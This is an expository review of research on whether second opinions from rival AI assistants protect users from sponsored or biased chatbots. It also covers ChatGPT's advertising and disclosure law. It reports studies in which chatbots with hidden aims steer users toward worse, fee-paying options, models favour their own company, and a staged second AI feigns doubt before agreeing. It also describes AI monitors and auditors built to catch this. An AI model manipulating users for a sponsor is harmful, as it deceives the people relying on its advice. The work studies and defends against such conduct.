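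Larger models also defer to wrong answers they are given. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had models including GPT-5.2 mark physics answers against a deliberately false solution. Every model marked less accurately than it did with no solution, and some correct answers received almost no marks. The false solution took the place of an official one, so the models had more reason to defer to it than they would to a rival chatbot.

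None of these experiments used a sponsored recommendation. Models might defer more to a pasted answer about which hotel is nicest, because no document clearly contradicts it.

### Favouring their own company or their own text

A rival's maker may also have an interest in the question. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable when the story was about their own company. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. On a scale where 1 means entirely favourable to the model's own company and entirely unfavourable to the others, xAI's models scored 0.15.

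The effect can be small or even reversed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models read a post and estimated the probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post was tagged with Anthropic's name, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the post was tagged with Google's.

A model's instructions can lead it to favor its own brand. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that GPT-4o in ChatGPT paired positive words with its own name and negative words with its rivals' names. The preference disappeared in the developer interface, where no system prompt identified the model. It returned when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and reversed when they told it that it was Gemini. A travel company that gives a rented model its own brand name might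 therefore make the model favor that brand without instructing it to. The study mostly tested word associations, though, and the effect on travel advice could be much smaller.

Two assistants share an incentive to favour a company only if both come from that company or its partners. Someone deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT can therefore get a useful check from a competitor's model, although the competitor may have a reason to understate ChatGPT's value.

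Models may also favour their own text, which matters when a user asks an assistant to choose between its own answer and another model's. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model in 96.6% of the comparisons where it gave a consistent verdict. The study's reference judgements favoured Claude in 88.0%, so most of the preference was justified.

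A third model isn't necessarily a neutral judge of the other two. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of the models they used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% correct to 41%).

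A bias that rival models share could come from a common mistake or a common incentive. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models giving advice in several areas repeatedly ranked AI-related options first. This preference may come from their training text, but it also suits the companies that make them. A student who asks three rival assistants what to study could get the answer "artificial intelligence" from all of them, even if no company had told its model to recommend it.

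## Experiments on people who receive advice from more than one AI

When two models give different answers, the user benefits only if they choose the better one. Most experiments on this choice have used advisors that made honest mistakes. A few have paired an AI that had a hidden aim with another AI that warned about it or argued against it.

### A second opinion beside the first

In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), crowd workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI recommended an answer for each review and was correct on 15. In the first experiment, some of the 428 workers also saw another worker's judgement beside the AI's.

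Lu and colleagues measured over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting its advice when it is right. Second opinions reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. When the second opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The rise in under-reliance applied to three times as many reviews, because the AI was usually right. At these rates, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the first advisor is wrong more than about a third of the time. Many of the models in the flight test steered customers more often than that.

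The second opinions were also poor. The reported agreement rates imply that the workers who agreed most with the AI were right about 72% of the time, and those who agreed least were right about 42% of the time. People were checking a fairly good advisor against a worse one. A second opinion might help more when the first assistant is sponsored and the second is an honest rival.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers reused the workers' judgements but told some participants that the judgements came from another AI. This label made no significant difference. However, a real second model would have made different mistakes from the workers.

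In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion by pressing a button, but only 75 ever did. Among everyone who had the button, under-reliance still rose, and over-reliance did not fall significantly. Lu and colleagues then took 31 people who had requested opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI, and matched them to similar people who had no button. Those who asked followed the AI's wrong advice 47% of the time, compared with 61% for those without the button, and their under-reliance did not rise significantly. This may be because people asked slightly more often when the AI was wrong. But the comparison is exploratory, and people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful in ways that the matching missed.

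### Advice from three or five AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants each judged 50 cases of one kind, before and after seeing advice from AI models. They predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The advisors were real but simple statistical models that could disagree with each other. Each was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into ordinary language.

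People were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. Their final predictions were more accurate with advice from three AIs than from one on income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating (medians of 68% and 64%), but not significantly more accurate on reoffending. Advice from five AIs was never significantly better than advice from one. When the five split three to two, the advice did not improve people's accuracy, and their confidence tended to fall.

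The table shows what people did when their first prediction differed from the advice. If a group was divided, its advice is the majority's answer. Each cell gives the results for income, reoffending and dating, in that order.

| Advice | Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | Corrected a wrong answer when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| One AI | 49%, 73%, 56% | 59%, 36%, 42% |
| Three AIs, all agreeing | 21%, 42%, 32% | 90%, 54%, 59% |
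| Three AIs, one disagreeing | 60%, 75%, 65% | 46%, 31%, 37% |

Agreement among the AIs increased both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income, people kept only about a fifth of their correct first answers, compared with about half when one AI was wrong. A single dissenting AI removed this effect.

Following a unanimous group was reasonable here, because the AIs were right more often when they all agreed. Some people described social pressure, and one wrote that they "had to go along" with the majority. But average ratings of pressure were below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change people's accuracy. Most people probably treated agreement as evidence, so agreement between rival chatbots can mislead people when it comes from correlated errors or a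 shared sponsor.

An operator could also stage agreement between AIs. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people discussed healthy eating with a persuasive AI. In some groups, another AI joined as a fellow listener, raised doubts, and then accepted the argument in the third of five rounds. People's attitudes changed more when this happened, while a listener that remained unconvinced limited the change. A booking site could use the same method by adding a second assistant that always doubts the sponsored ticket at first and then accepts it.

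### How people settle a disagreement

People tend to stay with the first advisor. In Lu and colleagues' second experiment, some people believed that both opinions came from AIs. When the second opinion usually agreed with the first AI, the researchers' statistical model implies that a typical person followed the first AI in 77% of the disagreements where it was right and 66% of those where it was wrong. Both answers appeared together, so the first AI's advantage may have come from its role as the main advisor as much as from the order.

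This ability to tell good advice from bad is much weaker than the 70% accuracy assumed in the earlier calculation, where two independent advisors steered in 50% and 37% of cases. If users responded to those advisors as the people judging film reviews did, they would settle about half of the disagreements correctly, no better than chance, and would do better to ignore the first advisor. But the people judging film reviews had no reason to suspect either advisor, unlike the people in Robertson's experiment who knew which one had a conflict of interest.

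People may also resist contradiction once they have made up their minds. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis, people's confidence rose by 0.96 scale points when an AI agreed with them and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed, although the second figure is an average of both rises and falls. Someone who has already accepted the first AI's answer might respond to a second AI's disagreement in the same way. However, in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, disagreement among three AIs did make people less confident.

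When two AIs disagree, people might also side with the one that sounds more confident. Tsuchiya and Baba cite research in which confident expression made an AI seem more reliable and phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance. None of the experiments described here paired a confident AI with a hesitant one. If people do favor the more confident AI, the operator of a sponsored assistant could easily gain an advantage by telling it to sound certain.

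### Two AIs with opposite aims

Researchers who study how people could supervise very capable AI have tested debates, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides. This resembles the case in Krishna and Morgan's model where two experts have opposite biases. The results are broadly consistent with the model's prediction that consulting both experts helps.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. In others, one copy argued for a randomly assigned answer. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard both sides and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard only one. When a single AI argued against a person's correct initial answer, the person kept that answer only 49.3% of the time.

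In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar science and technology. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single AI fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate group started lower, its final lead was only 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance with roughly 100 people in each group.

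Asking another model to settle the argument is less reliable. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small Gemma model's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People's own confidence was a more useful guide. In the experiments where people read a debate on the question they had to answer, they were right 61% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100.

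These debates had only two possible answers, so one AI always argued for the correct one. But two assistants with different sponsors might recommend flights at $1,350 and $1,300, and neither would argue for the one at $600. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that presenting an alternative did not make people less likely to follow an AI's wrong recommendations. The researchers think this was because the alternative was even worse.

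### An AI that monitors the first advisor

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of a conflicted AI and an unconflicted one. Its 120 participants discussed four decisions with an AI. For one decision, an AI broker helped them choose between three simulated funds. In some conversations, the broker tried to steer them to a worse fund that paid a high broker's fee. For roughly half of the participants, a second AI read the conversation and could send them private warnings after each of the first AI's messages.

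When the first AI had a hidden aim, people made the choice that served that aim 65.4% of the time without the second AI and 30.4% with it. In the investment decision, the rate fell by 45 percentage points. The second AI (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was a weaker model than the first (Gemini 3 Flash), so a second advisor can help even if it is less capable than the first.

The second AI also raised false alarms. When the first AI was honest, the second AI reduced the share of people who made the right choice by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment decision, it sometimes treated an honest broker's emphasis on the highest expected return as possible manipulation. If wrongly trusting a biased AI and wrongly doubting an honest one are equally bad, these averages imply that the warnings do more good than harm when at least one conversation in five involves a hidden aim.

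*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar monitor on 150 people who were planning a trip and preparing a work presentation. The monitor looked for tactics such as flattery and favouring particular brands. Warning people when a tactic appeared reduced the share of steered recommendations they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Requiring them to write a response to the warning gave no detectable extra benefit, and briefing them beforehand did not significantly reduce how often they followed such recommendations.

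The warnings changed people's choices but did not measurably improve their ability to spot manipulation. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, and those who received warnings did not report significantly greater awareness afterwards. Researchers therefore need to measure what people choose, because only asking whether they noticed a bias could miss a real benefit.

### Annotations that expose manipulation

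In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) studied a more detailed kind of warning. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as encouraging risky financial decisions. About half used an interface called DISARM, which put a label under each manipulative reply. Clicking a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, explained how it might work on the reader and described the incentive behind it.

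DISARM's annotations are a second opinion on how the chatbot gives its advice, not on whether an investment is good. An accurate annotator could therefore help without knowing anything about investments. But users who reject the chatbot's advice because of the annotations still have to find better advice elsewhere.

People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a scale from 0 to 100 without annotations and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%. People who saw the annotations also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30), less accurate and less helpful, and the chatbot as less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

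Their intention to act on the advice also fell, but less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions did. The annotations didn't affect people's confidence in their own beliefs, which rose by about 11 points out of 100 in both groups. Many people continued the conversation much as before. About 41% of the messages from people with annotations showed no resistance, 28% disputed the substance of the advice, and only 1% asked for sources or proof.

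The annotations revealed both the chatbot's aim and its tactics, so the experiment doesn't show which information helped. In the policy experiment described earlier, reading a chatbot's instructions, which also revealed both, roughly halved its influence. Neither result shows that naming the tactics would be enough if the sponsor remained secret.

Smith and colleagues also gave DISARM information that an outside advisor would not have. The manipulative chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM's tactic labels came from those choices. When a language model and two human annotators tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, the model agreed with the annotators barely more often than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The 78% reduction is therefore closer to what perfect labels could achieve than to what a rival assistant would achieve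 by reading the conversation. The monitors in *LLM Wardens* and *AI Watchdog* still helped without access to such information.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the ordinary case, in which a person asks a sponsored assistant for advice and then asks a rival the same question. None appears to have given people two commercially sponsored assistants, either. The closest experiment is by Wachowiak and colleagues, but their second AI monitored the conversation with the first instead of answering the question independently, and no group received advice from the second AI alone.

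The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues would be a good starting point, because the fees determine which fund is best for each saver. Researchers would need to add a third fund, so that two operators could have different sponsors and still both promote a worse fund. The advisors would be models from different companies, and neither would see the other's answer. Researchers could assign savers at random to seven groups.

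| Group | First advisor | Second advisor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Sponsored | None |
| 3 | None | No sponsor |
| 4 | Sponsored | No sponsor |
| 5 | None | Sponsored |
| 6 | Sponsored | Same sponsor |
| 7 | Sponsored | Different sponsor |

The sponsored fund should be the best one for about a third of savers. Otherwise people could do well by rejecting whatever a sponsored advisor recommended, and the experiment would not measure the harm from too much suspicion.

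The main measure should be money lost, meaning the payout from the best fund minus the payout from the fund the saver chose. Counting how often savers chose the sponsored fund would not be enough, because that fund would sometimes be the best one.

The most important comparison is between groups 3 and 4. If group 4 loses more than group 3, the sponsored advice is still doing harm after the check, and users would do better to replace the first assistant than to consult both. This would be true even if group 4 lost less than group 2, which would make the second opinion look successful. Groups 6 and 7 should likewise be compared with group 5. About 290 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group in which 20% choose a worse fund and one in which 30% do.

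Telling half of the savers which operators earn money from a sale would test whether disclosure helps them decide whom to believe. It should help most in group 4, where it would identify the honest advisor. Reversing the order of the answers for half of that group would measure how much the order influences savers. In an eighth group, savers would start with the sponsored advisor and could press a button to consult the unsponsored rival. The average loss across the whole group, including savers who never pressed the button, would measure how much a second opinion protects users who have to think of asking for one.

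## What is known about deployed assistants and the people who use them

A rival assistant is a better check if its operator doesn't earn money from the same kind of advice. By late 2026, several of the most widely used assistants showed advertisements and another was about to start. Outside researchers have measured these advertisements, but they have no reliable way to tell whether a company has also changed its assistant's answers.

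### Which assistants carry advertisements

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT still shows ads only on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, and not to accounts that OpenAI identifies as belonging to under-18s. Free users who opt out of ads lose image generation and some of their daily messages. OpenAI said in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, up from 20,000 in late August according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

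Google shows advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended them to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom were due to follow by the end of the year, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (Schwartz, 2026). Google promises clear labels, according to Sood, but labels don't guarantee that the rest of the answer is independent.

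Google's separate Gemini app has so far had no advertisements. In January, Google said it had no current plans to add them (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). By December, it was preparing to add them and planned to use people's conversations to identify when they might want to buy something (Adegbola, 2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*). The app has more than a billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). People who use it for a second opinion without advertising may soon have to look elsewhere.

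*LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a guide for marketers, reports that Microsoft's Copilot also carries advertisements and that Perplexity has given them up. According to the guide, Google and Microsoft fill their assistants' advertising space from campaigns that companies already run with them. An airline that advertises with both could appear in both assistants without planning to. Anthropic's Claude had no sponsored placements when Search Engine Land (2026) compared the assistants in the spring. An assistant without advertisements can still have a conflict of interest if its operator earns commissions, has its own products to promote or wants to keep people engaged.

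### What OpenAI promises about its answers

OpenAI says that its advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model, that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the answers, and that ChatGPT cannot see the advertisements by default. The last point matters because, in the Mount Sinai study of drug advertisements, a clearly labelled advertisement in a model's input changed its recommendations.

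An exception is when a user selects "Ask ChatGPT" to learn more about an advertisement, which adds the advertisement to the conversation. OpenAI says that advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT then says about it, but the models in the Mount Sinai study favoured the advertised drug without being told to. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, it can also draw on that conversation later, so a seller's claims might affect the answer to another question.

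OpenAI's promise covers only the advertisements it sells. When ChatGPT searches the web or calls an outside tool, it may read other companies' advertisements, such as those Pouryousef and colleagues found in the results that tools return to AI agents.

How OpenAI charges for advertisements also affects its incentives. According to its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI usually charges for each view or click, and recommends that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. If a traveller clicked an advertisement for the $1,350 flight to Mumbai, OpenAI would earn a few dollars whether or not the traveller bought the ticket. A booking site with a 10% commission would earn $135, but only from a sale. Charging by the click therefore gives an operator much less reason to push any one user towards an expensive purchase.

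OpenAI chooses between advertisers with what it calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In a standard auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose one airline bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.5, while another bids $3 and has a score of 0.9. Their totals are 2.5 and 2.7, so the second airline wins and pays 2.5/0.9, or about $2.78. Money can decide between two equally relevant advertisements, but a high bid won't necessarily make up for low relevance. (OpenAI doesn't give its exact formula in the guide.)

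OpenAI has changed some of its advertising rules since the launch. In February, it said it would show the most relevant advertisement first, but its help page now also lists bids as a factor. OpenAI still keeps advertisements out of conversations about personal health, but it now accepts some health care and finance advertisers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules between March and August. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a format that shows an advertiser's pictures while ChatGPT generates an image.

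OpenAI has consistently promised that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, predicts that this promise will come under commercial pressure, because people value ChatGPT for its answers and advertisers are unlikely to be content with a labelled ad box.

### An audit of ChatGPT's advertisements

In August, Friedler, Lurie, Metaxa and Ro Encarnación published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a large-scale analysis of who sees advertisements on ChatGPT. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) later discussed it in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the study's methods and results.

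The researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic compositions. Using 335 prompts, they held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT and collected 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, which is fewer than three advertisements per hundred conversations. Retailers and companies in the information sector placed about 57% of the advertisements. Most advertisements promoted a company instead of a specific product. They were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had said they would be.

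Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds of receiving one by 0.98. If this held across the whole range of incomes, an extra $50,000 would multiply the odds by 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. That would reduce the share of conversations with advertisements from, for example, 4% to about 1.5%.

The study doesn't explain this difference. Advertisers might have targeted certain audiences, OpenAI's system might have assigned some audiences a higher value, or the simulated conversations might have differed in other ways. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but they warn that their sample was too small to settle the question. In the flight test, models steered customers who seemed richer more often. The two results don't conflict, because the audit measured how often ads appeared,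 not whether anyone received worse advice.

SE Ranking, a search-marketing company, found advertisements in ChatGPT much more often, on about 26% of commercial prompts, according to *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026). *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the test used 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and that AI Mode showed advertisements about as often. The rate is probably higher because SE Ranking asked only about subjects with something to sell. About one in seven advertisements was for the wrong topic. In an example from Search Engine Land, a question about newspaper subscriptions produced an advertisement for an electricity provider.

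### Whether the answers themselves have changed

An outside auditor can record an assistant's answers, advertisements and labels, but cannot see its system prompt, the answers its developer rewarded in training, or the answer it would have given if its operator had no advertisers. Without that last comparison, a biased recommendation can look like an ordinary judgement. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) lists two other problems with outside audits: representative samples are hard to build, and the conclusions may be biased.

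The available evidence about ChatGPT's answers is indirect. AI Beat (2026) summarises an analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser. Each advertisement arrived as a separate object among the pieces of the answer. This fits OpenAI's account that advertisements and answers come from separate systems, but it shows only how the advertisements reach the user. If OpenAI had trained the model to favour a sponsor, the biased answer would still arrive as ordinary text.

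In SE Ranking's test, only 3.63% of the advertisers were also cited as sources in the answer. This is weak evidence that advertising doesn't lead to citations, because we don't know how often ChatGPT would have cited the same companies if they hadn't advertised. If that rate were 1.8%, advertising would have doubled their chances. The figure also misses any cases where ChatGPT recommended a company without citing its website.

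Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, claims to have found signs that OpenAI altered ChatGPT's answers to prepare for advertising. In a sample of 206,412 responses covering 43 brands, the average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4 at the start of December 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced its advertising plans. More than half of the brands had become less visible by the announcement. This is weak evidence, because an ordinary update to ChatGPT's search could have had the same effects. More citations aren't a sign of favouritism, and some brands lose visibility whenever a ranking changes.

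*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) takes a more systematic approach to detecting hidden aims. An auditor sees only an assistant's replies and has to decide whether its operator gave it an aim that conflicts with the customer's. The researchers built the dataset from 15 models, using aims they controlled. Such a method could help check the chatbots on shops' websites. It would be harder to validate on ChatGPT, because outsiders have no ChatGPT answers that they know to be biased towards an advertiser.

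ChatGPT's ad-free option allows a more direct test, because OpenAI says that choosing it doesn't change the answers. Researchers could open matching free accounts, switch a random half to the ad-free option, ask every account the same questions and count how often each group's answers recommended current advertisers. About 3,800 independent answers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that rate from 30% to 33%. That is far fewer than the 127,000 conversations in the audit, although repeated answers to the same question would count for less than answers to different ones.

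Even if the two groups received the same recommendations, OpenAI could have trained the model to favour advertisers everywhere. Researchers could test for this by tracking many brands over time and checking whether ChatGPT recommended them more often after they began to advertise, compared with similar brands that hadn't. But a company might start advertising just as it launches a better product, which would deserve more recommendations anyway.

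### People and products that consult several assistants

User numbers don't measure how many people check one assistant against another. ChatGPT and the Gemini app each have more than a billion users, but the two groups could overlap a lot or very little. Someone who uses both might use one at work and the other at home, and never ask them the same question. Few participants in Tang and colleagues' advertising experiment mentioned checking the chatbot's answers, but the participants were completing set tasks and had no money at stake.

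A survey could measure this better by asking people about their last important purchase. It would need to ask whether they put the same question to a second assistant, whether they pasted in the first one's answer, and what they did if the two disagreed. Having two assistant apps on a phone shouldn't count as getting a second opinion.

Some software consults several models for the user. LLM Council, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in November 2025, sends a question to models from several companies. Each model then ranks the answers without being shown which model wrote which answer, and a "chairman" model combines the answers into a final one. The program is free and lets users choose the models, but they pay for model usage through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models.

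With this arrangement, the model companies are paid for the amount of text their models process, regardless of what the user buys. The answers come through the companies' developer interfaces, so they avoid the advertisements in the consumer apps. But the models may still make the same errors, or repeat what a seller has published on the web.

A company that sold a similar service could reintroduce the conflict of interest. It might choose models whose developers offered it better terms, or use the system prompt to tell every model to favour the company's sponsors, so that three rival models would all favour the same ones. If the service showed only a combined answer, the user might never learn that two models had recommended the $600 flight and one the $1,350 flight.

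The model that combines the answers can also cause problems without a sponsor. It might favour models whose mistakes resemble its own, as the judges that Goel and colleagues tested did, or abandon a correct answer after reading a wrong one. Users have a better chance of noticing either kind of bias if the service shows each original answer and discloses who chose the models and who pays for them.

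### What the law requires companies to disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, but doesn't require them to disclose a commercial aim. A booking site could comply by labelling its assistant as an AI, even if the assistant recommended the $1,350 flight for a commission. In the policy experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, such a label had no measurable effect on the chatbot's influence.

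Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the EU's regulation on political advertising, which doesn't govern chatbots, would be a better model. It requires political advertisements to be labeled as advertisements and to name their sponsors. Advertisers that use personal data to choose their audience must also explain the main criteria.

Since 2022, EU consumer law has prohibited companies from showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. This rule suits an assistant that returns a ranked list of flights, but it is less clear how it applies to a paragraph of advice that praises one airline.

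Companies have little reason to disclose such aims voluntarily. In the policy experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it than people who saw only the AI label.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can break this law by omitting information, if the omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The Commission's endorsement guides apply the same principle to paid recommendations, and call for clear disclosure of any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect. American law can therefore require a company to disclose a commercial aim if consumers would otherwise be misled, whether or not the advisor is an AI.

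In 2020, the operators of LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission charges that they had sold higher positions in rankings they described as objective. An AI company that promised independent answers while selling recommendations could face a similar accusation. A public promise is therefore useful even when users can't check it, because it gives the Commission a specific claim to test.

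The Commission can also demand internal documents and testimony, which could reveal system prompts and training decisions that outside auditors cannot see. But such an inquiry doesn't by itself require a company to tell its users anything.

### A duty of loyalty

Another approach is to require companies to act in their users' interests. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that online services should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of a doctor or lawyer towards the people whose information they hold. Lange extends this idea to the developers of AI assistants, who would owe their users a duty of loyalty. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay from the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, describes the problem such a duty would address, which is that advertising gives the developer a second customer who has more money than the user and different interests.

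In Lange's account, the duty falls on whoever controls the relevant decision. A developer would be responsible for the aims it trained into a model, and by the same reasoning a booking site would be responsible for its own system prompt. A company could breach the duty without harming any user, so nobody would have to prove that a particular traveller had bought the wrong ticket. Its terms of service might not remove the duty, because the law can hold fiduciaries to commitments that their contracts disclaim.

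A company with a conflict of interest would have to eliminate it, neutralise it or stop acting as an advisor. It could eliminate the conflict by refusing advertisements and commissions. It might neutralise the conflict by keeping advertisements completely separate from the model that writes the answers, but it would need to show that the separation worked.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the main objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. A company's directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, what is good for shareholders will often be bad for users, and the directors cannot be fully loyal to both. Khan and Pozen also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as restricting the business model or reducing the power of dominant companies.

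Balkin replies that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users could take priority over shareholders' interests. This answers the legal part of the objection, but courts would still have to decide how much advertising a loyal company could accept. A strict interpretation might require OpenAI to stop showing advertisements and charge more people or offer them less, while a lenient one might let it carry on much as it does now.
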